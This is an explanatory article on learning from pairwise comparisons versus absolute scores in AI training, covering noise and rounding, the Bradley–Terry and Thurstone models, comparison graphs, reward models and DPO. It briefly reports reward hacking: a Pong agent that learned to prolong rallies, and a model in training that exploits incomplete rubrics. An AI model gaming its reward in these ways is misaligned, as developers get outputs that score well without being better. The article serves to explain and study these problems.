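# Learning from comparisons when scores are noisy or coarse: what pairwise labels resolve and where they fail

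## Scores, comparisons and how they are used to train AI models

Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of quality. A person, another AI model or a test program judges the system's outputs, and training then makes the better ones more likely. The judge can grade each output separately or compare two and pick the better one. These methods do not always give the same information. For example, raters might grade two chatbot answers to the same question 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, but most might choose the same answer when they see the two side by side and have to pick one.

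Annotators often prefer one of two answers that have the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge each of several thousand pairs of answers. The annotators first graded both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a draw. When the two helpfulness grades were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs. In the other 54.5%, their preferences roughly cancelled out, so the equal grades were a fair summary.

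### The basic terms

An *absolute score* is a number or grade that a judge gives to one output on its own, such as 3 out of 5. A *pairwise label* records which of two outputs was judged better. A basic pairwise label doesn't show how much better, but some interfaces also collect the strength of the preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers often reduce such answers to a winner and a loser before they train on them.

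A *tie* is a judgment that two outputs are equally good, which differs from having no judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game. Raters could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "cannot compare" answers. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a user study of six ways to collect opinions, includes one ranking screen that forces a strict order on all the options and another that lets people express indifference. The number of ties in a dataset thus depends on the rating interface as well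 as on the outputs.

Several pairwise labels can form a *partial order*, a consistent set of "better than" relations that may leave some outputs unranked against each other. "Consistent" means that the relations never run in a circle, as they would if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If A beats both B and C, and nobody has compared B with C, then A ranks first and the order of B and C is unknown. Absolute scores give a complete ranking instead. Grades of 4.0 for A, 3.1 for B and 3.0 for C rank B above C even if the difference between them is far smaller than the grading error. A developer can turn these grades into a partial order by keeping only the relations that the grading supports, which are A above B and A above C.

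### Noise, coarse steps and bias

Kitchen scales can go wrong in three ways. The reading may vary by a few grams each time someone weighs the same apple, which is random noise. The display may be coarse, showing only multiples of 10 grams, so apples of 151 and 154 grams both read 150. Or the scales may add 20 grams to every weight, which is systematic bias. People who call a rating "imprecise" often do not say which of these faults they mean, even though the faults have different remedies.

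Averaging many readings reduces noise, and human judgments contain a lot of it. In the data of Wang and colleagues, agreement between annotators on the direction and strength of their preferences was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely. Agreement rose to 0.843, partly because this selection removed disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series, also collects three to five annotations per pair and averages the three that agree most.

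Averaging reduces the error from coarse steps much less than the error from noise. A rater whose impression of an answer is always 3.4 will write down a 3 every time, and the average rises above 3 only if impressions vary enough for some raters to round up. Rounding can also hide a larger difference and exaggerate a smaller one. Answers worth 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, while answers worth 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4. The *resolution* of a way of judging is the smallest real difference in quality that it can detect, and noise and coarse steps both limit it.

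Averaging ratings does not remove bias, and the effect of a bias on a comparison depends on whether it affects both outputs equally. If a severe rater takes a point off every output, this *shared error* cancels when one grade is subtracted from the other. A preference for long or flattering answers does not cancel, because it favours one output in the pair. Lambert lists both preferences among the known faults of preference data. Side-by-side judging can also add a bias toward the output in a particular position. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. The helpfulness grades favoured the second response by about the same amount, which fits the first explanation, but annotators could see both responses when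 they gave those grades, so the grades do not rule out the second explanation.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while data from an *AI judge* (a language or vision model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs) have low noise and high bias. Human data may be more biased than this rule suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard account treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, so enough labels would average the noise out. The paper raises the possibility that changes in the rater's own state instead shift the labels systematically. Preference datasets typically contain only the prompt, the two responses and the label, so they provide little evidence for distinguishing between the two explanations.

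Any of these faults can produce a *label flip*, a pairwise label that marks the worse item as better. Flips from noise are most common in *near-ties*, pairs whose real difference is small compared with the noise in the judgment.

### Direct comparisons and derived pairs

In a *direct comparison*, a judge sees two outputs together and picks the better one. A *derived pair* is a pairwise label computed from two scores or measurements that were obtained separately. For example, if answer A got a 4 and answer B got a 3, the label is "A beats B". When a training file records both kinds of label as "A beats B", the label alone doesn't show which kind it is.

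Derived pairs are common. UltraFeedback, an influential 2023 dataset of AI judgments, gives each response a rating, and Lambert describes a simple way to turn these ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can check two answers separately, and developers then pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. A record that one program ran faster than another is also a derived pair if each was timed in a separate run.

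A pair derived from two scores contains no information beyond the scores. Equal scores yield no winner, and answers worth 3.4 and 3.6 yield the same kind of label as answers that are far apart. In a direct comparison, the judge makes a new judgment and may notice a difference that the scores missed. Wang and colleagues report that in their early experiments, pairs derived from scores were "comparatively lackluster" for training a model of human preferences. They suspect that people who rate answers individually bring different expectations to the task from people who rank them. If so, no later calculation can recover which of two answers scored 3 was better. Their data only partly separate rating from ranking, because the same annotators gave both scores and preferences in one sitting. The annotators also scored each answer with the other in view, so the scores are not strictly absolute.

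### From judgments to a trained model

Training on comparisons usually begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. In its classic form it then goes through four steps.

1. The model generates two or more outputs for each of many prompts. Lambert stresses that the outputs should come from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their patterns of writing.
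2. People, AI judges or test programs judge the outputs.
3. Developers fit a *reward model* to the judgments. This is a second model, often a language model with a new final layer, that gives any output a single number.
4. The language model generates fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

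For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT largely followed, step 3 used about 33,000 prompts and step 4 about 31,000.

A reward model of this kind learns from comparisons but gives each output its own score. These scores have no fixed zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the usual training objective constrains only the difference between the two outputs' rewards, so adding ten to every score would not change which output the model predicts will win. Other reward models learn to predict the raters' grades, and some take in two outputs at once and return only a winner.

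Raters may need to keep making comparisons while the model trains. Christiano and colleagues had a rater compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, while the agent was still learning, and they kept updating the reward model with the answers. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on and on. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of what mattered.

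Two other methods appear often in the evidence on comparisons. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairwise labels, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The scores may be absolute, but training uses them only relative to the group.

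### History

Psychologists used comparisons to measure things long before computer scientists did. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment", a model that uses people's choices between two items at a time to place items such as weights or handwriting specimens on a scale. He soon extended it to attitudes, which have no physical scale. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that A beats B is a logistic function of the difference between their hidden scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied this model in the 1920s. Early research on training agents from human feedback often relied on scores. In a system called TAMER, for example, people scored an agent's actions one after another. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, chose comparisons instead and fitted their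 reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". From 2019 researchers applied the approach to language models, including models that summarize text and follow instructions, and with ChatGPT it became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The 2017 paper based its reason for using comparisons on experience. It also tested scores against comparisons, but a program with access to the task's true reward supplied both, so the test did not involve human inconsistency. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them was hard. On the Atari games, the results varied by game, and neither was consistently better. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the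 method, notes that raters who judge each output alone have trouble distinguishing outputs of similar quality, but it also cites work by Kreutzer and colleagues in which annotators agreed with one another no better on preferences than on ratings.

### Judgments in use in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although in 2026 a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI model's judgment costs less than a cent. Academic studies have found that AI-generated preferences perform comparably to human ones. Lambert considers it an open question which tasks people still judge better than AI models.

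For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on automatic checks, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. This gives an absolute score, often the coarsest possible kind, pass or fail. Liu and colleagues point out that the method works only where there is an answer or a specification to check against.

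Rubrics have extended the idea to other tasks since late 2024. An AI judge checks the response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the developer combines the results into one score. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It has five hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and five softer principles, such as clarity and consistent style. Finer scoring steps do not remove bias, however. Liu and colleagues warn that a model in training can exploit an incomplete rubric, so a higher score may not mean a better answer.

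Some AI judges and reward models score outputs individually, and others compare them. In the survey's table of representative systems, the text-only entries dated 2026 are AgentV-RL, which scores one output at a time, and RationaleRM, which compares two. Liu and colleagues recommend scoring models when each candidate needs its own specific score, and comparison models when relative quality matters more than absolute quality.

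## Statistical theory: when a comparison tells more than two scores

A simple model of rating shows which errors a comparison removes and which it leaves in place. Suppose that the score a rater writes down is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + severity + item noise

In this model of a score, quality is the number the developer wants to know. Severity is the rater's habit of marking high or low, and it is the same for every output they score. Item noise is anything else that affected a particular score, such as a skipped paragraph or a moment's inattention. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely adopted version of this model, in which a rating is the true reward plus a bias plus random noise.

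### One rater or two

Let outputs A and B have qualities a and b. If a different rater scores each, the difference between the two scores is:

(a − b) + (severity of rater 1 − severity of rater 2) + (noise on A − noise on B)

When independent errors are subtracted, their variances add. Suppose severity has standard deviation τ across raters and item noise has standard deviation σ_score. If different raters score the two outputs, the variance of the difference is 2τ² + 2σ_score². If one rater scores both, severity cancels, which leaves 2σ_score².

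Suppose two outputs have true qualities of 3.3 and 3.1, and that rater severity and item noise are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3. If a different rater scores each output, the variance of the score difference is 2 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.90, a standard deviation of about 0.95. The true difference of 0.2 is then 0.21 standard deviations, and the better output gets the higher score about 58% of the time. If one rater scores both, severity cancels and the variance falls to 0.18, a standard deviation of about 0.42. The true difference is then 0.47 standard deviations, and the better output gets the higher score about 68% of the time. To do as well with separate raters, a developer would need to average the scores of five raters per output, because 0.90 is five times 0.18.

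The raters gave absolute scores in both cases. The improvement from 58% to 68% came from pairing, which means arranging for the same error to fall on both outputs. Comparing the outputs directly is a separate step with its own benefits and drawbacks. It always includes the benefit of pairing, because the same judge evaluates both outputs. If an experiment tests one person's comparisons against scores from several people, a gain that seems to come from comparing could therefore have come from pairing alone.

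Evaluations of language models often pair scores without comparing answers directly. Two models answer the same questions, and a program marks each answer separately, so the difficulty of the questions affects both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this paired analysis to all pairs of models to gain statistical power. Most of the remaining noise comes from models answering the same question differently on different tries, so averaging several tries reduces the noise further. Timing two programs on the same machine works on the same principle.

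Pairing also protects the order against distortions more complicated than a constant severity. One rater may score everything between 3 and 4 while another uses the whole scale from 1 to 5. Their scores are hard to combine, but, apart from noise, a distortion doesn't change a rater's order as long as it gives higher scores to the outputs that rater thinks are better. Correcting the scores afterwards is difficult. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

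Wang and Shah prove that scores can be more useful than the rankings they imply, even when raters' scales are unknown. Many researchers have concluded otherwise. In Wang and Shah's basic case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Rankings are useless here because each reviewer has only one paper to rank. Suppose that a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.8 and the worse one scores 0.2, so the better paper is ahead by 0.6. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7, so the worse paper is ahead by 0.4. The two assignments are equally likely, so always choosing the higher score is no better than guessing.

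However, the misleading gap is smaller than the correct one for any two increasing scales. Wang and Shah propose picking the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap. With one of their suggested formulas, this rule is right about 69% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 52% overall. The gain is small, but the rule beats guessing whatever the two scales are, and no rule without a random element is guaranteed to do so. The proof concerns rankings that agree with the scores. Wang and Shah set aside quick crowd tasks, where people's direct rankings may disagree with their scores.

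An apparent advantage of comparing can also come from calibration. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested language models as reviewers against human scores. Comparative reviewing did better because of where the scores fell on the scale, not because it ordered the papers better, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers evaluated each method at its own base rate.

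### Rounding to whole points

The next example leaves out severity and has raters round to whole points. Output A, worth 3.3, gets a 4 when item noise lifts it above 3.5, which happens about 25% of the time. Otherwise it nearly always gets a 3. Output B, worth 3.1, gets a 4 about 9% of the time and a 2 about 2% of the time. Multiplying these chances gives a tie in about 68% of cases, the correct order in 25% and the wrong order in 7%. With ties broken by coin flip, the order is right 59% of the time, compared with 68% for unrounded scores. In this example, rounding lowers accuracy about as much as using two different raters does.

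Reviewers' coarse scores also leave many papers tied at scientific conferences. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) proposes asking reviewers to rank papers too, then combining the rankings and scores into one finer score for each review.

Averaging many ratings also recovers most of the difference lost to rounding, if the ratings are noisy enough. Over many rounded scores, A averages about 3.25 and B about 3.07, a gap of 0.18, which is close to the true 0.20. With 25 rounded scores for each output, the averages are in the right order about 95% of the time, compared with 99% for 25 unrounded scores. Rounding roughly doubles the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy.

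A steadier rater is worse at separating the two outputs. If item noise is 0.1 instead of 0.3, A rarely crosses the boundary at 3.5, and the averages settle at about 3.02 and 3.00. With no item noise, the two outputs always tie unless raters differ in severity and each rater scores both. For example, a rater who marks 0.3 too high perceives the outputs as 3.6 and 3.4 and scores them 4 and 3. With the severities in the earlier example and no item noise, about one rater in five would separate the outputs, always in the right order.

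AI judges that give nearly the same score every time can come close to the noiseless case. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI judges of speech and found that making clips louder changed one judge's average score by 0.000, yet the same judge preferred the louder version in 59% of pairwise trials. The comparisons had higher resolution, but they revealed a bias toward loudness, which training on such labels could pass on to another model.

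### Why two scores do not already contain the comparison

A comparison can tell more than two scores only if it is not computed from those scores. Anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher, but nobody can recover the scores from "A beats B". A comparison computed from the scores can at best match them, because of the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about the thing they measure.

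Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) explain the flaw in this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. The inequality applies to comparisons derived from scores but not to direct comparisons, because a direct comparison is a new observation with its own noise. If coarse kitchen scales give two apples the same reading, the readings can't show which is heavier, but putting the apples on opposite pans of a balance might.

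In most of the seven crowdsourcing tasks that Shah and colleagues ran, direct comparisons of items contained fewer ordering errors than comparisons derived from separate scores. The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two items by scoring each one and then subtracting.

The comparison is a new observation, but it may be a poor one, because a judge who has to hold two long answers in mind may make more mistakes than one who reads a single answer. If the judge supplies both scores and a comparison, the developer can use them all, and the extra data cannot hurt if the developer models their errors correctly. With a limited budget, the choice between scores and comparisons depends on how noisy each is.

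### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry formulas

Measuring the noise in a comparison requires a model of how judges choose. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, known as Case V, the judge perceives the difference a − b plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_comp. The judge picks A if the result is positive. This gives:

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / σ_comp)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Pairs derived from one rater's unrounded scores follow the same formula, with √2 × σ_score in place of σ_comp, which gives the 68% in the example.

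The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal outputs each win half the time. An output that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88%. The model can also be written by giving each output a positive strength, e^a or e^b, so that A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Some authors divide a − b by a noise parameter, as in Thurstone's formula, while others choose the units so that this parameter is 1. The logistic curve is similar in shape to Thurstone's and is convenient to fit by computer.

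Both formulas use only the difference between qualities, so researchers usually fix the zero point by making the estimated qualities average zero. Both also treat the judge's errors as random, so a judge's steady preference for longer answers ends up in the estimated qualities. Neither can represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites evidence that language-model judges sometimes have such circular preferences.

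### How noisy a comparison can be and still win

For a single pair, the Thurstone formula gives a simple threshold. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, a method for training language models on wins and losses, show that a direct comparison orders two outputs more reliably than two scores when:

σ_comp < √2 × σ_score

The factor of √2 appears because a difference between two scores contains two errors. In the running example, if one rater scores both outputs, a comparison is more informative than the scores only when its noise is below 0.42. That threshold rises to 0.95 if a different rater scores each output, and to about 0.9 if one rater scores both but rounds to whole points. A moderately noisy comparison can therefore be more informative than coarse or unpaired scores, but less informative than one careful rater's scores on a fine scale.

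Zhao and colleagues also measured the two kinds of noise, using a language model to judge creative writing that experts had graded. They report 4.5 times less noise for comparisons than for scores. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the model's scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' grades, and converting such scores to the experts' scale makes their noise look very large. The model's direct comparisons were also weak, at 55% correct for pairs whose expert grades differed by one point.

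Ordering one pair is also easier than estimating the quality of many outputs from many judgments. For estimation, scores have an advantage that the threshold doesn't account for, because they can show that one output is far better than another, while a basic pairwise label shows only which is better.

The first theorem of Shah and colleagues takes this into account. Suppose that there are d items and a budget of n judgments, with n large. In one design, raters score each item n/d times, with normally distributed noise and no severity. In the other, judges compare every possible pair equally often, following Thurstone's model. The theorem concerns the *minimax risk*, which is the expected error of the best estimation method in the worst case it might face. The average squared error per item is then:

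- **Scores:** d × σ_score² / n
- **Comparisons:** between 0.0008 × κ × d × σ_comp² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_comp² / n

The formula for scores holds because each item gets n/d scores, so the variance of its average score is σ_score² divided by n/d. In the formula for comparisons, κ is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible item, multiplied by the chance that it loses. Both chances depend on B, the furthest that any item's quality may lie from the average. κ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks toward zero as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise.

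Both errors are proportional to d/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of judgments, so changing either number doesn't affect which method is better. The choice depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Shah and colleagues recommend estimating each method's noise with a small pilot on items with known answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that for an error tolerance of ε, comparisons need on the order of 1/ε samples while scores need 1/ε², so the advantage of comparisons grows as the tolerance shrinks. They measure error differently, but the theorem does not suggest such an advantage, since both of its errors shrink at the same rate.

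When two items differ greatly in quality, comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap. If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the gap in quality might be three times the noise or thirty times. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error is unbounded if there is no limit on how far apart the qualities can be. Scores avoid this problem if their scale is wide enough.

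The theorem establishes how the errors scale, but its constants are too loose to settle most practical choices. Even with κ at its maximum of 1/4, the constant for comparisons could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 80. Comparing is then certain to be better only if the noise in scores is more than 8.9 times the noise in comparisons, and scoring only if it is less than 0.014 times. If B equals the comparison noise, the undecided range between these two ratios widens to about 0.004 to 100. The 2015 paper proves the same scaling for a wider class of models and leaves the exact boundary to future work.

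The real boundary is probably much less extreme. When all items are nearly equal in quality and the sample is large, standard statistical theory gives a constant of about 0.79 (π/4) for comparisons. Comparing is then better if σ_comp is below about 1.13 × σ_score. This is stricter than the √2 threshold for a single pair, because an estimate based on scores can use their size as well as their order. The calculation counts a comparison and a score as one judgment each, although a comparison requires the judge to examine two outputs.

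Ji and colleagues studied a problem closer to AI training, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset which action to take in each situation. They allow a rater's bias to stretch or compress the scale, as long as better actions still get higher ratings on average. When this distortion is extreme and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, learning from comparisons has a better guarantee than learning from ratings. When the same bias and uncertainty affect both kinds of data, comparisons have no provable advantage. They think comparisons succeed in practice because human preferences probably contain less bias and noise than human ratings, a claim about people that theory cannot establish.

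### Which pairs to compare

Scores place every output on a scale directly, but comparisons do so only if they link all the outputs together. Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding the same number to the qualities of A and B would fit the results equally well, so nobody can tell from them whether A is better than C. In a *comparison graph*, each output is a point, and a line joins any two outputs that judges have compared. Estimating all the qualities on one scale requires this graph to be connected, meaning that a chain of lines leads from every point to every other.

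The results must also link the outputs. An output that has won every comparison has no finite best estimate under the Bradley–Terry model, because raising its estimated quality always improves the fit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites the exact condition for finite estimates, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. It must be possible to get from any output to any other by moving repeatedly from one output to another that it has beaten at least once.

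Estimates from connected graphs can still differ greatly in accuracy. The table gives the growth rates that Shah and colleagues derived in 2015, converted to average squared error per item. The rates are for n comparisons spread evenly over the lines of the graph.

| Shape of the graph | Different pairs for 100 items | Worst-case error per item grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: every item meets every other | 4,950 | d/n |
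| Star: one central item meets all the others | 99 | d/n |
| Expander: each item meets four others, with no bottleneck | 200 | d/n |
| Path: each item meets only its neighbours in a line | 99 | at least d²/n, at most d³/n |
| Barbell: two complete groups of 50 with one link | 2,451 | at least d²/n, at most d³/n |

A star and a path use the same number of different pairs, but in a path the errors accumulate along the line. The barbell has many pairs but only one link between its halves, so any error in that link shifts all the scores in one half relative to those in the other. When only a small number of comparisons can be made, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander rather than the complete graph, because it reaches the same rate without comparing every pair.

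Treating each comparison as a one-ohm resistor in an electrical circuit gives a way to calculate these effects. If judges compare A and B ten times, the ten resistors are in parallel, and the resistance between A and B is 0.1 ohms. If they also compare B and C ten times, the resistance from A to C through B is 0.2 ohms, the same as five direct comparisons would give. Adding ten direct comparisons of A and C lowers it to 0.067 ohms, equivalent to fifteen direct comparisons. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) that, with enough comparisons per pair, the relative error in estimated quality scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do substantially better.

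Han and colleagues bound the error for each pair of items separately. One part of their bound depends on the resistance between the two items, and the other on how well connected the whole graph is. In a well-connected graph where no pair is compared more than once, the resistance between two items is close to 1/k + 1/m, where k and m are the numbers of comparisons involving each item. Two items with 20 comparisons each have a resistance of about 0.1, even if they were never compared with each other, which is the same resistance that ten direct comparisons alone would give.

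Some comparisons are also more informative than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two outputs four units apart gives about 7% as much information about their difference as comparing two equal outputs, because the better output almost always wins. Repeated comparisons of near-ties are therefore the most informative for estimating quality, even though their labels flip most often.

Preference data for language models rarely form one connected graph of outputs, because judges usually compare answers to the same prompt. The answers to each prompt therefore form a separate component of the graph.

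## Theory of training: how a set of comparisons becomes a model

A reward model can learn from disconnected comparisons because it computes every score from the text of the prompt and the output. All the scores depend on the same internal numbers, the model's *parameters*, so a comparison of two answers about tax also changes the scores of answers about cooking. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. On that site, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate each model's strength separately. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each answer only once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating each answer's score separately would require at least on the order of N log N.

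### From known pairs to scores

Training starts with a list of the known pairs. For a partial order in which A beats both B and C but nobody has compared B with C, the list has two entries, "A over B" and "A over C". Each entry gets a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the current scores fit it:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here r is the score that the model gives to an output, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. σ gives the model's predicted chance that the better output wins. The developer adds up the losses of all the pairs and lowers the total by *gradient descent*, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

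At each training step, the gradient of the loss weights each pair by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred item's current score minus the other's. This weight is the probability that the model assigns to the result opposite to the label.

| Score gap (better minus worse) | Predicted chance that the better output wins | Loss | Weight in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
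| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training thus works hardest on pairs that the model has in the wrong order and nearly ignores those it already separates widely.

In the example with three outputs, suppose all the scores start at 0 and the developer adjusts them directly, with a step size of 1. Both pairs start with a weight of 0.50, so A rises by 0.50 for each pair, to 1, while B and C each fall to −0.50. The gaps are now 1.5, so the weights drop to 0.18, and the next step widens the gaps only to about 2.05. B and C still have equal scores because no entry in the list separates them.

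In a real reward model, B and C would get different scores, because each training step changes shared parameters instead of individual scores. If people preferred answers with worked examples in the dataset's other pairs, and only B has one, B will score higher than C. The simplest version of this idea dates from 1973, when the statistician Springall made each competitor's strength a weighted sum of its measurable features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the pairwise loss can also recover differences in true quality, given enough data and a smooth enough relation between features and quality.

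Shared parameters also change which pairs are most useful. Near-ties are the most informative pairs for estimating the qualities of individual outputs, but comparing two nearly identical outputs gives little information about which features matter. If a single feature determines quality, the most informative pair is about 2.4 units apart, where the better output wins about 92% of the time. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments where a strong reward model supplied the labels. Reward models trained on the two middle-ranked responses out of ten often failed to improve the choice of responses, while those trained on the best and worst responses worked much better.

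### The DPO loss

DPO applies the same pairwise loss to the language model itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high average reward without drifting too far from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The best possible model for this goal gives response y to prompt x with probability:

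π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π_ref(y|x) is the response's probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Computing it is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The troublesome last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

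loss = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

- **y_w and y_l** are the preferred ("winning") and rejected ("losing") responses to prompt x.
- **π_θ(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and θ stands for its parameters.
- **log [π_θ / π_ref]** is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.
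- **β** converts these changes in log probability into units of reward. A small β means that the model must change its probabilities a lot to produce a given gap.

Each training step pushes up the log probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. Each pair's weight follows the same rule as in the table, with β times the difference in log ratios as the gap. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the log probability of the rejected response falls further.

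### Full rankings

Judges sometimes rank several outputs at once. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry model to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best output from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If a, b and c are the qualities of three outputs, then:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

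If outputs A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1 and 0, then under Plackett–Luce A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.49. The training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. With only two outputs, Plackett–Luce is the same as Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO also works with Plackett–Luce.

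A simpler method is to split the ranking into pairs and apply the pairwise loss to each. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, this method also approaches the right scores as rankings accumulate, because any two outputs in such a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. Once a judge has ranked A above B and B above C, A must be above C, whereas a separate comparison could have put C above A. A judge who misreads C may also get both of C's pairs wrong. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of three equally good outputs is as informative as about 2.3 independent comparisons, not 3, and a ranking of four is as informative as about 3.8, not 6. Developers who count every pair as a separate judgment will therefore overestimate how much evidence they have.

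### Unranked pairs and ties

An unranked pair adds nothing to the loss, so the model's scores for the two outputs depend entirely on what it learns from other pairs. A tie, however, is evidence that the two scores should be close, so recording every missing comparison as a tie would wrongly push together the scores of outputs that nobody has compared.

The simplest way to handle real ties is to drop them. For Llama 3, a family of language models, Meta collected four grades of preference but trained with DPO only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better". This discards paid judgments, but forcing a winner onto every near-tie can be worse. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on translation. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The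 best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered translation quality at almost every distance from the reference model.

Another option is to give a tie a *half label*. The pairwise loss then becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible results:

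loss = −z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap)

Here the gap is A's score minus B's, and z is 1 if A won, 0 if B won and 0.5 for a tie. A tie pulls the two scores together. At a gap of 2, it pulls with a weight of 0.38, about three times the weight with which a win for A would push them apart.

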